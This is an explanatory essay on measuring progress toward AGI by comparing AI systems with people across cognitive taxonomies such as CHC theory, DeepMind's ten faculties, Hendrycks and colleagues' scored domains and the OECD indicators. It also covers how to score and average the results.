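# Measuring progress toward AGI with human cognitive taxonomies, and handling AI capabilities that humans lack

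## What a cognitive taxonomy is and why AGI is measured with one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across their whole breadth, though definitions differ on how well it must perform and how much of that breadth it must cover. Several research groups now try to measure how close AI systems have come, using a method borrowed from psychology. They take a cognitive taxonomy, which is an ordered list of the abilities that make up intelligence, test an AI system on each entry, and compare its results with those of people. The broad entries at the top of the list, such as perception, memory or reasoning, are called faculties. Each faculty is divided into narrower abilities, and each of these has test items that a person or a machine attempts.

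*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that goes from a broad ability to a single test item. One of its ten broad abilities is working memory, the ability to hold information in active attention and change it. The paper divides working memory by the form of the material into textual, auditory and visual kinds. Textual working memory includes plain recall and "transformation sequence", which means updating a short list while following instructions. A sample item gives the list 10, 20, 30 and asks the test-taker to append 40 and then reverse the list. The right answer is 40, 30, 20, 10. The item is included because someone who understands the instruction and still gets it wrong probably has trouble holding and updating information in general. The whole method depends on that inference from item to ability to faculty.

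### How psychologists arrived at the lists

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the correlations between cognitive tasks are overwhelmingly positive across populations and sets of tests. Spearman proposed that one underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains these correlations.

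Factor analysis is a statistical method for turning such correlations into a list of abilities. A psychologist gives many tests to many people, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and assumes that a few hidden variables, called factors, produce the pattern. With a single factor *f*, a person's standardised score on test A is *a* × *f* plus a remainder specific to that test, and the score on test B is *b* × *f* plus its own remainder. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two tests must equal *a* × *b*. For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.7, the tests should correlate at 0.56. If both are vocabulary tests and they correlate at 0.75 instead, one factor does not explain the correlation, so the psychologist adds a second factor that the tests share, perhaps verbal knowledge.

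Psychologists did this for most of the twentieth century, and in 1993 John Carroll published a survey of the results. Carroll arranged the factors in three levels. The top level is *g*, a general factor on which nearly all tests depend. The second contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned), and the third contains narrow abilities. Psychologists combined this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and they note that by the 2000s almost all the major clinical intelligence tests followed its design, explicitly or not. Their endorsement is not fully independent, because one of their co-authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading author on CHC theory.

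Researchers still disagree about what the factors are. The first principal component, a close statistical relative of the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in a set of test scores, but Krakauer distinguishes that regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered the alternative explanation that if different tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, their scores will correlate even without a general capacity. A plainer limit for AI is that factor analysis relies on differences between people. An ability produces no correlations if everyone has it to the same degree or if no one has it, however many tests psychologists give.

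Besides correlations, experimenters and neuropsychologists look for dissociations, cases where one ability fails and another survives. Two abilities that can be separated this way probably deserve separate entries in a taxonomy. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980 that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill, which showed "knowing how" surviving damage to "knowing that". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper that poses the problem examined here, for their entries on the learning and memory of skills, which they keep separate from memory for facts. They also separate low-level vision (detecting contrast or colour) from high-level vision (recognising an object), citing work on visual agnosia, a disorder of object recognition. They concede that the boundary between the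 two levels of vision is fuzzy, and that psychologists have left many debates about human cognition unsettled.

### Why AI researchers borrowed them

Most definitions of AGI refer to people. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and pointed out that Legg and Goertzel's leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

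A taxonomy is used to choose the tasks, and a human baseline is used to compare the AI system's results with people's. The baseline consists of the scores of a defined sample of people on the same tasks, under the same conditions. The choice of sample can decide the result. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so the standard for English writing comes from literate, fluent English speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper that tabulates competing definitions of AGI, includes a much stricter one, under which an AI must outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

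This became a practical concern on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually look back on the release as the arrival of AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

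It is hard to say what either Huang or Brockman was asserting. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but the September post did not mention that benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) noticed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang and Nvidia defined AGI differently, as top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardized tests across a range of fields. It also quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that people have their own definitions of it. Both men also had a commercial interest in the answer, as the AI critic Gary Marcus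 remarked of Huang. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg interviewed, applied the standard of a well-educated adult and concluded that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

The AGI Society, an association with its own conference and journal, examined the two claims a week after the release. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its reviewers compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some of the results were very strong, but nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions.

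The history of ARC-AGI suggests that even a good benchmark cannot establish on its own whether a system is AGI. François Chollet released the test in 2019 to measure flexible reasoning. The test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule, and completes a new grid. When an OpenAI model made a large advance on the test, some researchers called the result a breakthrough toward AGI. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, objected that the test was "so specific and weird" that nothing about it was general. The third version replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 99.9 percent on it when the harness, the software around the model, preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 percent with the standard harness. According to the AGI Society, the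 organisation that runs the test warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

A benchmark of this kind samples a small part of what people can do, and a high score doesn't show how well a system would do on the rest. Averaging many benchmarks does not obviously help, because nobody chose them to cover the full range together. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI, complained to Science News that many developers publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown of which kinds of question the model got wrong. A taxonomy at least gives testers a list to work through, so they can see which parts they haven't tested.

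### From levels to faculties

In DeepMind's first attempt to measure progress toward AGI, in 2023, Morris and colleagues rated systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks at which it reaches a given standard). A "Competent AGI" would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They placed that year's chatbots one level lower, at "Emerging". Their framework had no list of cognitive abilities, and they said that firm classification would have to wait for a standardized set of tasks.

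Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues filled that gap with ten abilities adapted from CHC theory and a single overall score, on which GPT-4 reached 27 percent and GPT-5 reached 57 percent. Both models are now well behind the frontier. DeepMind's 2026 framework, which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, also has ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues drew them from cognitive science at large and report a separate result for each. They wanted to fix what they saw as two problems with earlier efforts, which had not covered the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) make only a modest claim for the approach, describing cognitive science as "one important piece of the puzzle".

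### Capabilities outside the list

In the DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that bears on every framework of this type. They think it certain that AI systems will develop "cognitive capabilities that do not map neatly onto our taxonomy", and say this has already happened. They name two capabilities not found in humans. One is LiDAR perception. A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing reflected laser light, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points that a system such as a self-driving car can interpret. The other is native image generation, in which a model outputs images directly, without a body or a separate drawing program. They write that future versions of the taxonomy will have to explore how to "identify, characterize, and incorporate these emergent components of intelligence", but they do not propose a way to do it.

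In the DeepMind passage, "emergent" means an element of AI intelligence that lies outside the taxonomy, whether it arrived suddenly or engineers built it on purpose, as they did with LiDAR perception. Readers may misread the word because AI researchers often use it for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow.

The admission combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the list covers everything *people* do, which is open to doubt. Burnell and colleagues mention touch, smell and temperature perception but do not work them out in detail, because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. Psychologists can investigate such omissions by looking for a human ability that no entry accounts for, using the correlations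 and dissociations that produced the lists.

The list could be complete for people and still omit things that AI systems can do. The old methods are much less help in finding these gaps, since they start from human test scores and injuries. A century of factor analysis could not have identified LiDAR perception, for example, because no one who took the tests had it.

It is also unclear how much such a gap matters for judging AGI. If AGI means matching human abilities, the gap arguably does not matter. No person can perceive laser returns, and nobody thinks people less generally intelligent for it, so by that standard LiDAR perception does not affect how close a system is to AGI. Burnell and colleagues define the milestone this way, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. But they also offer the taxonomy as a way to understand a system's strengths and weaknesses and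 to inform those who govern it. For that purpose, a profile that omits whatever people cannot do may leave out some of what a regulator or user most needs to know.

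## What the main taxonomies include and leave out

Anyone who measures an AI system with a human cognitive taxonomy has to choose one, and there are at least four serious candidates. Two research groups wrote theirs to track progress toward AGI, and the other two come from research on how AI will affect jobs. The taxonomies have between nine and fourteen entries, and they differ enough to change a result. For example, a household robot that often drops plates would show a weakness on three of them but not on the fourth.

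### Two lists written to measure AGI

Burnell and colleagues begin with eight faculties they regard as the building blocks of human cognition. Perception is taking in sensory information, and generation is producing outputs such as speech, text, movements and computer commands. Attention is focusing on part of the available information. Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills, memory is keeping and retrieving them, and reasoning is drawing valid conclusions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as judging how likely its answer is to be right. Executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses, keep behaviour directed at a goal.

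The taxonomy also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each require several of the other eight faculties at once. To solve a problem, a system has to represent it, recall relevant knowledge, break the problem into parts, make a plan and carry it out.

Burnell and colleagues use a fairly loose rule for inclusion. They list an ability if research on people suggests that it matters for general intelligence, and that research can be experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients or computational models. They describe what a system can do and ignore how it does it. For this reason they have no separate entries for short-term and long-term memory, which are terms for brain mechanisms that an AI system may not share. They ask only how well the system keeps track of information over time. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the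 ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed, propensities and creativity out of their taxonomy. They don't count speed as a faculty because how fast a system solves a problem depends partly on its thinking strategy, but also on its hardware and network connection. They still want testers to record speed for every faculty, since a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it. Propensities are what a system tends to do, such as taking risks, as opposed to what it can do. The taxonomy does include deception and persuasion as abilities, under social skills, so a system that could deceive people expertly but never did would presumably get full marks for deception.

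Creativity is the least convincing of the three exclusions. Researchers commonly define a creative output as one that is both new and good. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out because judgements of quality are subjective, especially for something entirely new, and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. These reasons have some merit, but their problem-solving faculty includes "knowledge discovery", the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science. It's hard to see how anyone could grade that without judging whether the ideas are new and good.

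Hendrycks and colleagues started from tests that psychologists already give people. Their ten domains are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, auditory processing, visual processing, working memory, and two for long-term memory, one for storing information and one for retrieving it. The domains cover abilities that well-educated adults frequently have, so a system needs neither specialised job knowledge nor the combined knowledge of all educated people. They leave out motor skills, touch, and the kinesthetic abilities in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the kinesthetic omission as a limitation.

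Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10 percent of the total score, so the way they divide the abilities also sets the weights. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an earlier version of CHC theory that also has ten broad abilities. In that version, long-term storage and retrieval form a single ability, while processing speed and reaction speed are separate. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory in two and merge the two kinds of speed, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of their score and speed a tenth. With equal weights, the earlier division would have given long-term memory a tenth and speed a fifth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many possible.

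The main advantage of starting from intelligence tests is that many of the tests already exist. Burnell and colleagues have a broader list of ten faculties, but they report large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of them: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Two lists written to study work

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) describes a list of abilities intended for policy makers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wanted to compare AI with the full range of abilities that people use in their jobs. Economists usually divide jobs into tasks, but there are thousands of tasks, and a single one often requires several abilities that AI may acquire at different rates. There are far fewer basic abilities, and human abilities change slowly, so a list of them should remain usable as AI improves.

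The result is nine AI Capability Indicators. Four concern thinking: problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and memory, learning and knowledge. The other five are language, social interaction, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each indicator is a scale with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Where no suitable test exists, the experts use their own judgement.

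Different teams wrote the OECD's scales, so the scales overlap in places and leave gaps. In the language scale, an AI system's level depends partly on what it knows, how well it reasons and how it learns, although a separate scale covers knowledge and learning. The scale for robotic intelligence combines perception, movement, language, social interaction and problem solving, because it is meant to capture what it takes to act independently in the world. Hearing has no scale and is covered mainly through spoken language. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and lists the overlaps, missing capabilities and inconsistent human comparisons among the things to fix.

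The OECD's technical report contains a tenth draft indicator, for consciousness, which the organisation deliberately left out of the June 2025 release. The published ratings date from November 2024 and are a poor guide to current systems, but the categories are still in use. The OECD (2026) compared AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations across the same nine domains, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

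José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold drew on a much wider range of sources. In 2019 they published a list of fourteen abilities assembled from six existing lists. Tolan and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, describe the process. Two of the six lists come from the study of human intelligence: the broad abilities of CHC theory and the "primary mental abilities" of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. One is the table of contents of a book on animal cognition. The other three come from AI: the subject areas of a leading AI journal and two proposals for testing general intelligence in machines. Hernández-Orallo and Vold matched synonyms and related terms and tried to keep the number of abilities manageable.

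The fourteen are:

- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning, sequential decision-making and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition and confidence assessment

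This is the only one of the four lists with an explicit rule for when two abilities deserve separate entries. They stay separate if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The rule resembles the dissociations that neuropsychologists look for, but it doesn't require an actual patient who has one ability and lacks the other. That makes it usable for machines and animals, but also very permissive. For example, one can conceive of a system that adds perfectly and cannot subtract, but nobody wants separate entries for addition and subtraction. In practice, the number of entries must have been limited largely to keep the list manageable.

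Tolan and colleagues exclude very specific skills, such as driving or music, and very general traits, such as creativity and general intelligence, which would influence everything else. They say that processing speed is not a proper ability. They omit smell because they kept only the two most representative senses, sight and hearing. They also leave out personality because they say a developer can imitate its range by changing a machine's goals.

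They used the list of fourteen abilities to connect jobs with AI research. They had 59 kinds of work task, with data on how much each matters in 119 occupations, and 328 AI benchmarks. Matching tasks to benchmarks directly is hard because they have so little in common. None of the work tasks requires skill at Go, for instance, but a system that plays Go well has to plan, and planning is useful at work. So six annotators marked which abilities each task absolutely requires, discussed the results and marked them again. An ability counted if at least two annotators chose it. Resolving conflicts and negotiating required seven abilities, including mind modelling, planning and self-control. Carrying heavy loads required sensorimotor interaction, navigation and attention. Standing required none, so some of what a body does counts as non-cognitive even under a list that includes bodily action.

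### Where the lists disagree

All four lists include vision, memory, language and some kind of reasoning. They agree much less about speed, social ability, learning and bodily action.

| | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Tolan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | CHC theory and human intelligence tests | Human abilities used at work, with expert judgement | Six lists from psychology, animal cognition and AI |
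| **Categories** | 8 basic and 2 composite | 10, equally weighted | 9, with five levels each | 14 |
| **Speed** | Outside the list, but recorded for every faculty | A domain of its own | No scale of its own; time limits matter in manipulation | Outside the list |
| **Social ability** | A composite faculty | Spread over reasoning, knowledge and vision | A scale of its own, and part of several others | Mind modelling and social interaction; communication is separate |
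| **Learning** | A faculty separate from memory | Mostly under long-term memory storage | Together with knowledge and memory, and part of other scales | Together with conceptualisation and abstraction |
| **Bodily action** | Motor control, under generation | None, apart from moving a pointer | Two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence | Sensorimotor interaction and navigation |

Some of these differences follow from what each list is for. Employers need to know whether a robot can unload a dishwasher, so the OECD has reason to include manual skills. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system's mind is as versatile as an educated adult's, and a person who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent. Whether to include speed also depends on the list's purpose. Speed matters in a workplace and is a standard part of human intelligence tests, but in a machine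 it may mostly reflect how much hardware the system runs on.

The taxonomies also sometimes put the same ability in different categories. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. Hendrycks and colleagues put it under on-the-spot reasoning, which makes sense given their sample question. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the test-taker is asked whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. A test-taker can get this right by noticing that Mary cannot see into a closed can, which is much like any other inference. Burnell and colleagues put theory of mind under social cognition, next to reading facial expressions, following social norms and negotiating. This also makes sense, because people normally use all of these together when they deal with one another. The OECD includes theory of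 mind in level 3 of its problem-solving scale, but also treats it as part of social interaction, where it names the lack of theory of mind as one of the things holding AI back.

The placement affects what a reader can learn from the results. Suppose a system is excellent at logic and bad with people. In the DeepMind framework, it would get a low score for social cognition, so the weakness would be easy to see. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it would lose some points for reasoning, where theory of mind makes up a fifth of the domain, and perhaps a few more for common sense and for recognising emotions in faces. A reader of the ten domain scores might not notice that these losses are related.

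The two groups disagree about what working memory covers as well as where it belongs. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a separate domain that includes both holding and changing information. Their tests include recalling a short list of nonsense words and answering questions about a film. Burnell and colleagues list working memory among the executive functions and define it as manipulating information in pursuit of a goal, such as rotating an image in one's head. They argue that it is not just a kind of memory, since it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. A system that could repeat the nonsense words but not alphabetize them would have a mixed result within one domain under the first scheme, but adequate memory and an executive weakness under the second.

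Working memory can reasonably be classed as a separate domain or as an executive function. A separate domain suits a developer who wants to know how much a model can hold in working memory, and intelligence tests have long treated it as a distinct ability. Grouping it with executive functions suits someone who wants to explain why a model that remembers its instructions still loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

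### Whether faculties are discovered or stipulated

If faculties existed independently of how we classify them, as the chemical elements do, we would expect careful researchers to produce similar lists. The overlap among the four lists is some evidence that they do exist in this way. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, also note that their list of 18 capabilities "converges substantially" with other recent ones.

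However, the lists are not independent. One is based on CHC theory and another draws partly on it. Hernández-Orallo helped write the fourteen-item list, the OECD's scale for metacognition and the list of 18, and Burnell and colleagues thank him for feedback on theirs. Because the researchers read the same psychology and comment on each other's drafts, their agreement that memory is important is not surprising.

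Prunty and colleagues went further than the others in using data to revise their list. They had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much of each capability some 19,500 benchmark questions demand, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.38 and 0.81 for 16 of the 18 capabilities. Prunty and colleagues dropped the other two, for which the correlation was 0.09 or less. One was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The other was attention and inhibitory control. DeepMind includes attention among its ten faculties.

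The result shows that a taxonomy entry can be backed by decades of psychological research and still be unusable with a particular set of tests. It does not show that attention doesn't exist, because the raters were judging benchmark questions, and a short written question may be a poor test of attention.

Prunty and colleagues then merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight, because questions that demanded a lot of one often demanded a lot of others. This overlap makes it hard to infer with a statistical model which capability a system lacks when it gets a question wrong. They grouped capabilities whose ratings rose and fell together, but they had to choose the cut-off, and a different one could have produced a different number of groups. They note that the correlations may show only that the benchmark questions tend to require the merged capabilities together, not that the capabilities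 are alike. New questions written to isolate each capability might well separate them again. They returned to the original 18 when they asked 410 employees what their jobs require, so the right number of categories depended on the purpose even within one paper.

The evidence probably narrows the choice of taxonomy but does not settle it. The studies of amnesia give researchers a good reason to distinguish skills from facts, but they do not show whether that distinction belongs at the top of a taxonomy or three levels down, or whether ten headings are better than fourteen. Authors decide those questions based on what the list is for. Burnell and colleagues more or less say so when they describe theirs as a practical framework and not "*the* definitive account" of cognition.

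A taxonomy can leave out a capability that humans have, which makes it harder to use these lists to find capabilities that humans lack. Creativity, for example, has its own scale in the OECD's taxonomy but no heading in the other three, although people clearly have it. Hendrycks and colleagues include generating images and short videos under visual processing, while DeepMind gives native image generation as one of its two examples of a capability not found in humans.

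## Scoring an AI system against people

After choosing a taxonomy, researchers still have to convert a system's answers into a comparison with people. The ten separate results used by Burnell and colleagues can give quite a different impression of a system from the single percentage used by Hendrycks and colleagues. With either method, the result can depend heavily on the software around the model.

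### DeepMind's three stages

In the first stage, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate one ability, because if a system fails a reasoning test that also requires good eyesight, a developer can't tell which ability was lacking. The tasks should range in difficulty for people and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. The tasks for each faculty should also use several formats, since a system may do well at multiple choice but badly when it has to write out an answer. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

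The tasks should also be held out, meaning that their writers keep them private, because a system that saw the questions or solutions during training may only be repeating them. Secrecy is hard to maintain with a proprietary model, because an outside tester normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried a possible remedy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, which used cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for such models easier to trust.

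In the second stage, people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues require participants to have an upper secondary education because they want to know how a system will perform in real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling. They do not say which country's adults the sample should represent, which could matter because the share of adults who finish secondary school varies a lot between countries.

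The third stage produces the cognitive profile, which shows where the system's score falls in the distribution of human scores for each faculty. If 1,000 people take the reasoning tasks and the system scores higher than 620 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. Testers repeat this for the other nine faculties.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles for a system. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real-world situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty can match almost anyone in the sample at anything, though even then the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

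The middle profile is demanding because few people would have it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, which makes the combination more common. Even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven would qualify. A system slightly above the median on all ten is therefore a better all-rounder than most people.

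### How far to trust a percentile

The 1,000 people are a sample, and a different 1,000 would give a slightly different result. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 0.62 and *n* at 1,000, the standard error is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentile points, so the true figure probably lies between 59 and 65. With 100 people, the standard error would be about 5 points. Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter test in which a system has to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

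They name three other sources of uncertainty that recruiting more people does not remove. The first is task quality, since a badly worded prompt can change a result dramatically. The second is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The third is randomness in the AI system, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

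*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this randomness on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model got credit for a family only if it answered all four variants correctly on each of four runs.

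If each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, a model would get all sixteen answers in a family right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families. Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general.

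A percentile can also mislead when nearly everyone does well. Suppose almost all adults get 98 or more out of 100 simple counting questions right. A system that gets 97 would rank near the bottom, although it makes only one more mistake than many of the people above it. The raw score would be more informative for a user who wants something counted.

To build the profile, testers also need one score per faculty for each person and each system. Burnell and colleagues mention simply aggregating the task results. They also mention a more sophisticated option, item-response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question. With simple aggregation, a system that has excellent vision but no hearing could get a respectable score for perception.

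### One score for everything

Hendrycks and colleagues score a system against a description of what a well-educated adult can do, without recruiting a human sample. The system earns points for each part of the description it satisfies. Each domain has 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

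Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks in the description, using the best tests available at the time. This is much cheaper than testing 1,000 people, and developers cannot train a model on the questions in advance because there is no fixed set. However, two assessors could reasonably give the same system different scores.

The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 break down as follows, with each domain scored out of 10:

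| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Systems with different abilities can get the same total score. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one learns from new experience. A system with 5.7 points in every domain would also score 57 percent, but it would be mediocre at mathematics, could remember last week's conversation, and would suit quite different work.

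The geometric mean penalizes uneven profiles much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean is zero.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a compromise that uses a family of averages. Each one is calculated by raising every score to a power *p*, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/*p*. This gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. Fourati averaged the results over values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

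Fourati lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16 percent, but the true value is zero because GPT-5 has a score of zero. The formula avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of 0.000001, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With a floor of 0.001 the geometric mean would be about 31 percent, and with 0.000000001 it would be about 8 percent. The final measure is much less sensitive to the floor. Using the true zero instead would lower GPT-5's 24 percent by only a point or two.

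### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

Fourati objects to the ordinary average because it lets excellence in one domain make up for failure in another. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, and learning is of little use without long-term memory. In engineering, too, the weakest component often limits what a complex system can do. On this view, a system that cannot store anything new is not 57 percent of the way to general intelligence, however good it is at mathematics.

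This seems right about what "general" means, but the evidence comes from people and may not apply to machines. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, and a severe deficit in one often impairs the others. GPT-5, however, had full marks in mathematics with no long-term memory storage, which suggests that at least some of these dependencies don't carry over to machines.

A strict average such as the geometric mean also tracks progress erratically. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1 percent of the maximum, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39 percent, while its ordinary average would rise by 0.1 percentage points. If the memory storage score stayed at 0, no improvement in the other nine domains would change the geometric mean. Fourati similarly rejects the strictest averages because a measure of progress should respond to gradual gains.

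Fourati also argues that the 24 percent fits other evidence, because versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. But the closeness of these numbers means little, because the first is an average over ten cognitive domains and the others are percentages of puzzles solved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, and hardly anyone would infer from that alone that it has almost the full range of human abilities.

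The choice of average has little effect on whether a system counts as an AGI, because under any of these averages a system reaches 100 percent only if it has full marks in every domain. The choice does affect how far away an incomplete system appears to be. Someone tracking improvement from year to year has reason to prefer the ordinary average, while someone deciding whether to rely on a system would do better to look at the ten domain scores.

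### Testing a model or a whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, meaning the model with its harness and built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how the parts work, and the parts may not be separable. Testing the model alone would also provide little information about how the product performs in use.

They acknowledge two problems with letting a model use tools. The intelligence that testers attribute to the model will depend on its harness, which is a bit like concluding that people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say that, at the very least, the people in the baseline should have the same tools.

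Kelly and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the DeepMind framework, made the opposite choice for *Humanity's First Exam* and limited it to single prompts so that the results would reflect the model alone.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large an effect a harness can have. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline. A system gets 100 percent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

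The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who failed probably makes the standard somewhat harder to meet than a median of everyone who tried.

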